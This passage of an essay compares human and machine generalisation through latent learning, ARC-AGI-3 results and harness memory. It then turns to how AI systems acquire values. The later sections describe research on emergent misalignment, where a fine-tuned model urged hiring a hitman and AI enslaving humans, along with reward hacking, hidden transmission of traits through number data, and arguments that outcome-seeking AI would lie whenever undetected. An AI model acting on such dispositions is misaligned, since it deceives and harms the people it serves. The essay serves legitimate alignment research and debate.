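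Another experiment is evidence against the idea that broad data are enough. The network trained on 20,000 facts in one direction and on the reversals of 19,800 of them, yet it scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals. It could reverse facts in its prompt, but this ability didn't transfer to facts stored in its weights. In the experiments with Gemini, it helped to include text that stated the tested facts in the other order.

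The researchers also built a version of the rats' maze. Each maze contained 20 objects, and an agent practised finding 15 of them while passing the other five many times. It was much worse at finding those five when they later became its goals. In one version of the experiment, the agents learned from rewards and from a second objective, reconstructing what they had seen and read. Adding the second objective was therefore not enough to produce latent learning here, although the main results don't show how the agents would have done without it.

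Lampinen and colleagues propose a remedy, **episodic memory**, which stores particular experiences so that the learner can retrieve them later. In the brain, this depends on the hippocampus, and in some experiments damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in rats. A model that can't name Aristotle's teacher from its weights can do so if it retrieves the sentence about Plato into its prompt.

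To test the idea, the researchers gave networks relevant past examples during both training and testing, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. The networks then did very well on the held-back reversals and the unpractised code symbols. In the mazes, they improved but still found the five objects much less often than the practised ones. Giving the networks only irrelevant examples did not help substantially, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gains.

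Retrieval also helped little unless the network had learned to reason from what it retrieved. Some training texts stated a fact and its reversal together, which gave the network practice at using one part of its prompt to work out another. Without such texts, a network with retrieval scored only about 12% on the held-back reversals, and without the equivalent practice on codes it scored about 6%.

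These experiments also left out the hardest part, finding the right memory, because the researchers' program always supplied the right past example. If a system finds the right memory with probability *r* and then answers correctly with probability *u*, it succeeds through memory with probability *r* × *u*. When *u* is 90%, a system with perfect retrieval succeeds in 90% of cases, but one that finds the right memory only 30% of the time succeeds in 27%. People also often fail to remember things at the right moment.

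### Whether an objective could do the same

For reversals, a different objective can replace episodic memory. Kitouni and colleagues trained a network with random masking, and it learned to answer in both directions. In a maze, an agent could practise imagined routes to every object it passes, in case it later needs to reach one. An objective that rewarded this practice would produce latent learning.

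The drawback of a training objective is that someone, or evolution, has to decide in advance what to practise. Suppose a learner has 100 experiences a day, and 1,000 questions could later depend on each. Practising every answer would take 100,000 exercises a day, while storing the experiences would take 100 records. With memory, the learner can work out an answer once it knows the question. An objective is more attractive when there are few possible questions or the answer has to come quickly, as when an animal needs to escape.

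Lampinen and colleagues expect natural intelligence to use both methods, and the hippocampus appears to replay experiences during rest as well as during decisions. An objective could also train a network to use its memory well. Their results are therefore good evidence that adding memory is an efficient remedy, but they don't show that current objectives are adequate for a model that has memory.

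### Unfamiliar games

Newer models allow a test on a much larger scale. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small games that measure how efficiently a player learns something new. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on cells, and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from text would give little direct help.

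The foundation reports that people can solve every game, in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each one completed all its levels at first sight. It left out games that didn't meet this standard. Many games had six or more successful players, but a typical person wouldn't solve them all.

The score measures experience as well as success. If a typical successful tester completes a level in *h* actions and a model needs *a*, the model scores

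(*h*/*a*)²

for that level, with a small bonus allowed for beating the tester. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that fails gets nothing. Thinking costs nothing, and later levels count for more.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The first published figures, in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, differed slightly and put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ahead with 0.37%. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the usual human number of actions on a level, so any completed level would have scored about 4% or more. The models were therefore failing to complete nearly all the levels. A model would score about 0.5% by completing only the first of five levels, at a human pace, in four of the 55 games in the test set.

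The scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can see and remember. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own method of managing context.

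In a run with OpenAI's method, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful tester on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Within a single game, it therefore needed less experience than most people. The comparison isn't perfect, because the foundation paid its testers a bonus for solving games and nothing for saving actions, so a person who enjoys pressing keys to see what happens would look inefficient. But the models didn't know how the foundation would score them either.

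### One model with two kinds of memory

Both tests use the same weights, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is rare evidence of what memory contributes. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's method also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), without these settings GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after each move and had to work out the game again. In long games, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. The table shows how much the scores changed for the same model with the same amount of reasoning.

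| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Foundation's harness | OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These large effects fit the memory explanation well. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with OpenAI's memory settings and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the summaries of past moves may account for much of the gain. The scores are for both settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

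However, OpenAI trains its models with these memory settings, so the Standard harness removes something they have learned to rely on. The gap may therefore be partly due to the unfamiliar setup. A person who had to forget every thought after each move would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that she generalised poorly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that every customer can use but objects to software built specifically for the benchmark.

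Astra's notes are also relevant to the study by Han and McClelland. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the next steps of its plan. For example, "Extend8 to3; retract10 to2" described changes to two coloured mechanisms. Condensing information into this shorthand is much like turning a list of statements into a ranking. The older models in the chess study didn't form efficient representations on their own, but evidently some language models do.

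This kind of memory is still more limited than a person's. It carries information from one move to the next, but the model's weights stay the same, so there is no reason to think Astra would play its hundredth game better for having played the first 99. The foundation's testers tried about nine games in a session and could have improved at the format as they went.

### Results since September

The pattern seems to have continued. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about results that the foundation released in December, gives scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 100% with its provider's memory settings and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% under the same two conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that memory is important for other companies' models as well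 as OpenAI's.

The article also reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's prize for the best paper. Their method keeps a complete record of what a model has seen and done, and lets the model search the record by writing code. This resembles the episodic memory that Lampinen and colleagues propose, except that the model has to find the right memory itself. Memory isn't always enough, though. In tests that *ARC-AGI-3* reports, an early version of this approach raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at zero on another.

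### What undisclosed training hides

Developers changed far more than memory between March and September. They haven't published these models' training data, objectives or architectures in enough detail to show which change raised the Standard scores from 0.50% to 62.7%.

The models may have practised on similar games. The foundation kept its test games private and made them different from the public ones, so a model can't have memorised the answers. But a developer could generate a very large number of games in the same style and train a model on them. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 once used the benchmark's usual number code for a puzzle's colours, although neither the code nor the benchmark's name was in the prompt.

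There is some evidence that gains on ARC-AGI-3 are narrow too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. A single private benchmark is limited evidence, and ARC Prize credits Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 result to better reasoning.

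If the models did practise on such games, their scores would still reflect a real skill, since they had to work out new rules in each game. But the scores wouldn't be evidence that the models generalise from ordinary experience, as most of the human testers presumably did. Developers would have used training to give the models what a person brings from everyday life and a few video games.

### Whether models still generalise worse

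Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people could be about finished models or about how they learn. Two apprentices could end up equally good at cooking in any kitchen, even if one learned in a year, as a person might, and the other needed a thousand years.

In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 results strongly supported the claim that people generalise better than finished models, but they no longer do. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Astra scored higher than that on the private games, even with the Standard harness. These results cover small games with fixed rules and a definite goal, which ARC Prize warns don't represent the complexity of the real world.

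Other evidence on finished models is mixed. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reviews work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and reports that models do well on familiar examples but much worse on unfamiliar ones. He concludes that they are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. But his review also includes a case where people and models were tested unequally. Transformers had seemed to fail at matching verbs to subjects in long nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." When Andrew Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt, roughly as experimenters give people instructions, a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people.

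The claim about learning is much harder to dismiss. In the chess study, people and models learned the same new facts, and fine-tuned models needed more repetitions than people and generalised less. The experiments on latent learning show why a network can fail to generalise even when it remembers its training perfectly. These studies used small or older models, and these findings apply to training that changes the weights. A model can learn faster than a person when it learns from its prompt, as the chess study and Astra's games both show.

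That ability to learn from a prompt came from training, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure how much experience that training required. The human testers had lived for a few decades and had never seen these games. Astra's developers haven't said how much text or how many games they trained it on. To test Sutskever's claim directly, a developer would have to train a model on a known amount of ordinary experience, exclude similar games, and measure how quickly scores on new games rise as that experience grows.

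## What the difference implies for learned goals and values

Training affects what a learner tries to do as well as what it knows, so two learners could know the same facts and have different motives. The dispute about objectives therefore matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. If people's concern for others comes from particular innate training signals, a system trained without those signals might learn everything about kindness without wanting to be kind.

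### From innate signals to concern for others

Steven Byrnes, who divided the brain into learning and steering subsystems, gives the most detailed version of this argument. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he attributes much of human morality to what he calls Approval Reward. This makes a person feel good when someone she likes is thinking about her and seems pleased, and bad when that person seems displeased. Sympathy Reward is the same response to a friend's feelings, whether or not the friend is thinking about her. Byrnes suspects that a small circuit in the hypothalamus produces both, though nobody has confirmed this.

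Learned predictors then connect these signals to concepts that were absent during human evolution. As Marblestone explains in Asterisk, someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires feels shame, although no innate circuit encodes the concept of a scientist.

According to *Social drives 1*, merely thinking of something can trigger a reward in people. Someone alone can imagine what her friends would say and feel proud or ashamed. Byrnes thinks this is how people come to value honesty for its own sake. He contrasts this with a robot whose trainer secretly presses a reward button on seeing it follow the rules. He expects such a robot to learn to want the trainer to notice it following the rules, rather than to value following them for its own sake.

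Suppose a cook drops a steak while nobody is looking. He would lose 5 units of reward by replacing it, and 100 if he served it and a customer found out, which has a 1% chance of happening. If only events affect his reward, serving the steak has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so he serves it. If he would also lose 10 units immediately from imagining his friends' disgust, he throws the steak away. A cleverer cook could cut the chance of discovery to one in a million, which would remove nearly all of the expected loss from being caught but would not reduce the loss from imagining his friends' disgust.

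### Copying people and pursuing outcomes

Language models train without such signals, yet they usually behave considerately. Byrnes explains this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues that, in practice, a system can achieve impressive feats in only two ways. It can copy what skilled people do, or it can search for actions that achieve its goal. A model that copies people also copies their decency, but a system that searches will use any effective means, so it will avoid lying only when it might get caught.

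Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from copying, and therefore can't go far beyond what people already know. He thinks developers will either replace them with systems that search for outcomes or change them until they do the same. In both cases, he expects the resulting systems to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

This argument assumes that human concern for others depends on innate social rewards, and that people could not acquire it from general learning and culture alone. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, puts more weight on culture. In *Alignment is social*, she argues that shared norms and institutions, from everyday conversation to courts, align people's behaviour. The two views may be compatible, because norms could determine what earns approval while an innate reward makes people want it. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk cites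 some evidence for innate social drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant, and dopamine signals in songbirds correct a bird's mistakes when it practises alone but not when it sings to a mate. Neither finding shows that a similar circuit produces sympathy in people.

Another premise is that rewards for outcomes produce ruthless agents by default. A capable agent would refute this premise if it learned only from such rewards and still refused to exploit people when it could do so safely. Programmers have long seen reward-trained agents exploit loopholes, which supports Byrnes. But a game-playing program that exploits a bug doesn't know that people exist, so it can't show indifference to them.

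The claim that language models owe their abilities to copying is more open to challenge. It would be false if training on rewards gave models important abilities that pretraining had not. Yue, Chen and colleagues found that rewards mostly bring out existing abilities, which supports the claim, but AlphaProof's success counts against it. One reader objected that developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did when the papers Byrnes relies on were published. However, if the claim is false, his conclusion becomes more worrying, because training on outcomes would already be shaping the models.

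Byrnes's argument also assumes that open-ended discovery requires selecting ideas by their outcomes. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build new sciences, the models would need some way to decide which ideas to keep. He thinks only results could guide that choice for long, and the influence of human text would fade over the centuries. The assumption would be false if the models built new sciences while still choosing ideas the way people did in the text they learned from.

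A reader replied that human scientists also judge ideas by results without becoming ruthless, so perhaps a model could copy that whole process. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the way the person learns, at least for subjects outside the model's training data. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games weakens this answer only slightly, because nothing it worked out changed its weights.

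### Values from a history of rewards

The same reader suggested that a system could begin by copying people and keep human-like goals as it learned to pursue outcomes. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory gives a reason to think this is possible. A shard is a learned tendency that becomes active in certain situations and favours certain actions. For example, a cook whose first employer praised him for cleaning as he went may now tidy any kitchen he enters, even if nobody praises him.

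On this view, a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, but the learner does not necessarily come to want the reward itself. Similarly, Pope said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that training adjusted GPT-4 to reduce its prediction error, but that reducing this error is not GPT-4's goal.

If rewards work like this, the order of training can matter a great deal, because early habits affect which actions a learner later tries. Suppose a child can win praise by honest work or by flattery, and both always succeed. She chooses each in proportion to its past successes, starting with one imaginary success for each. Over her first 99 attempts, a teacher has her work honestly nine times, and she chooses freely the other 90 times. If the nine lessons come first, her chance of choosing honesty afterwards is 10/11, or 91%, and on average it stays there through the 90 free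 choices. If the free choices come first, with the same lessons and rewards, she enters the lessons with an average of 46 honest successes out of 92 and leaves with 55 out of 101, which gives her a 54% chance of choosing honesty.

Pope and Byrnes both think that the genome puts little specific content into the cortex, that the cortex learns mostly by prediction, and that rewards direct this learning throughout life. Byrnes also accepts that the order of training can matter. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he considers stopping rewards from changing an agent's desires after a certain point. This might prevent the agent from learning to exploit loopholes, but its final desires would then depend on the path its training took.

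According to shard theory, an agent with an early habit of honesty may avoid lies that would have been rewarded, and so never learn to value lying even as the rewards continue. Byrnes doubts that sincere honesty would come first. He argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because a learner that predicts people's reactions has to track how it appears to them. He also finds shard theory wrong or unsatisfying as an explanation of human decency.

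Pope and Byrnes also disagree about what an AI system would have to share with people to acquire human values. Pope thinks the best approach is to reproduce the process that forms those values, as a painter might copy a painting by painting it again. A photograph would match the colours better but miss the texture and anything else nobody had thought to measure. He thinks language model training is already close to the human process, and closer still when developers mix human preferences into pretraining. Byrnes thinks this similarity is too general to help, because the process also needs the particular rewards that make people care about the feelings of others.

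Researchers could test the disagreement about order by giving two copies of an agent the same lessons in honesty, one before and the other after it has had chances to benefit from lying. Both copies would then continue to train on rewards that they could earn by lying. If shard theory is right, the copy with early lessons should stay more honest even as it becomes more capable. On Byrnes's account, the difference should shrink as that copy finds more lies it can get away with.

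### Whether prediction transmits values

A more optimistic view is that human writing already contains human values, so a model acquires them by learning to predict that writing. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* argues that people cooperate by simulating what others want, and that satisfying those wants often feels good in itself. An AI that can simulate people's preferences would have most of what it needs to respect them.

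Pope describes one way this could work. When people are asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they first think of firefighters carrying her to safety, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. Their sense of what is likely favours acceptable plans. A model that has learned what people would probably suggest favours the same plans, without a separate reward for saving lives.

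This seems to explain a good part of why language models behave well, and Byrnes accepts that they pick up some effects of Approval Reward by imitation. But text also records cruelty and fraud. To minimise its loss, a model must learn to predict a swindler's letter as accurately as a nurse's. Next-token prediction therefore gives the model the ability to write as either, but doesn't determine which it will write as when it answers a user. *Desired behaviors* quotes the OpenAI researchers who argued that further training was needed because predicting web text is a different objective from following instructions "helpfully and safely".

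### How a narrow lesson spreads

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that a little training on one bad habit can do much more damage than it should if pretraining had given models a stable set of good values. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

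The fine-tuned model also changed in ways unrelated to programming. The researchers asked it a selected set of open questions, such as what to do when bored or when tired of one's husband. The original GPT-4o never gave a harmful or hostile answer to these questions, but the fine-tuned model did so 20% of the time. It suggested hiring a hitman and said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

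Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The second control kept the architecture, the loss and the code the same and changed only the request. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intention its answers imply, which is malicious when it hides a flaw from someone who wants help but not when a teacher has asked for the flaw.

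Like the apprentice who saw the chef salt water for pasta and potatoes, this model could have learned either a narrow rule ("write insecure code") or a broad one ("harm the user"), because both fit its examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites researchers who argue that the broad solution is more stable and gives a lower loss.

The broad solution seems to be available before fine-tuning begins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of patterns in a model's internal states that are common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model not trained on bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are good evidence that the patterns are a cause of misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*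 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

These results partly support the claim that text transmits values, including bad ones. Betley and colleagues found the effect even in a model that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't depend on later training to be a polite assistant. Pretraining apparently teaches a model what a malicious character is like in general, and training on one narrow behavior can then make the model act like that character in other ways too.

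Training data can also pass on a disposition without describing it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. This works when the two models have the same or very similar starting weights, so it doesn't show that people or unrelated models absorb values from numbers.

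Flawed rewards can have a similar effect to bad examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. Misalignment on other tests rose at about the time a model learned to cheat, and it didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to. When the training prompts presented the trick as acceptable, models that cheated stayed about as well aligned as those that didn't. Training a model beforehand on documents with the same message made it state that cheating was compatible with good behaviour, but did not stop misalignment from spreading to other tests.

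This fits shard theory fairly well, since the outcome depended on which behaviour training reinforced and in what situation. Betley and colleagues' results fit it less well. Misaligned answers became more common when the questions resembled the training format, as one would expect of tendencies tied to situations. But a habit learned in programming also affected advice about marriage, which a theory of separate, situation-specific tendencies wouldn't obviously predict.

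The effect is also less general than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It usually appeared after a model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because in their tests the model was still improving at the task after misalignment began to rise. The rates are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and describes the reason misalignment spreads broadly as still contested.

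The controls show that the loss on a task doesn't determine the motives a model learns from it, because the data and the starting weights make a large difference even when the loss is the same. The experiments show much less about architecture, because they all used transformers already trained on an enormous amount of human text. A network with another design might learn only the narrow lesson. Testing Byrnes's theory would require repeating the experiment on a model with something like Approval Reward, which nobody has done.

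### Whether to copy the brain's signals

If innate signals make people care about one another, developers might try to build similar ones into AI. But human brains also produce cruelty, war and a desire for status, and Byrnes agrees that nobody should copy human drives "slavishly". He thinks people also have a Schadenfreude Reward, which makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and a Provocation Reward, which makes them want to pick fights. Both are reversed versions of the rewards for friends, and he would leave them out.

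Status-seeking is harder to remove. *I don’t think that theory [social status] explains quite as much* argues that the genome couldn't specify status as a goal in its own right. Byrnes believes the desire for status grows out of Approval Reward, which also produces pride in being honest and helpful. A programmer therefore couldn't remove that desire by deleting one line of code and still keep the good effects. A superintelligence that wanted admiration might find it easiest to brainwash people into admiring it.

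An agent with sympathy but no Approval Reward would also be unsafe. If it wanted only for people to feel good, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes wants Approval Reward as a counterweight because it can lead to respect for other people's wishes, but he doesn't know the right balance between the two. He also worries that the agent's sympathy could be misdirected, so that it ignores people or spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

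Byrnes's greatest doubt is that people may behave well partly because others could catch them, while a superintelligence would be powerful enough to have little to fear. But he observes that he hates the idea of being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind, yet is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them. He concludes that pride in honesty can be more than fear of exposure, though only under certain conditions. He tentatively favours making an agent dislike confusion and enjoy understanding, in the hope that it would come to admire honest people and take pride in being like them. He says this plan might work and that there is currently no other.

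In Asterisk, Marblestone proposes imitating the brain's methods of teaching itself without copying the brain exactly. The brain maps he wants might show which signals lead to friendliness. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has cited the maternal instinct as a case in which a baby influences a far more capable mother, and Marblestone thinks such research could make the idea testable. But he warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

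Others doubt that safe AI needs such human motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers don't have to build systems with long-term goals they would be happy to see the systems pursue to the extreme. A system with stranger but more limited motives could be safe enough to help with alignment research, especially before it becomes superintelligent. Byrnes would answer that companies will pay enormous sums for AI that can found businesses and invent new sciences by itself, and that such work requires long-term goals.
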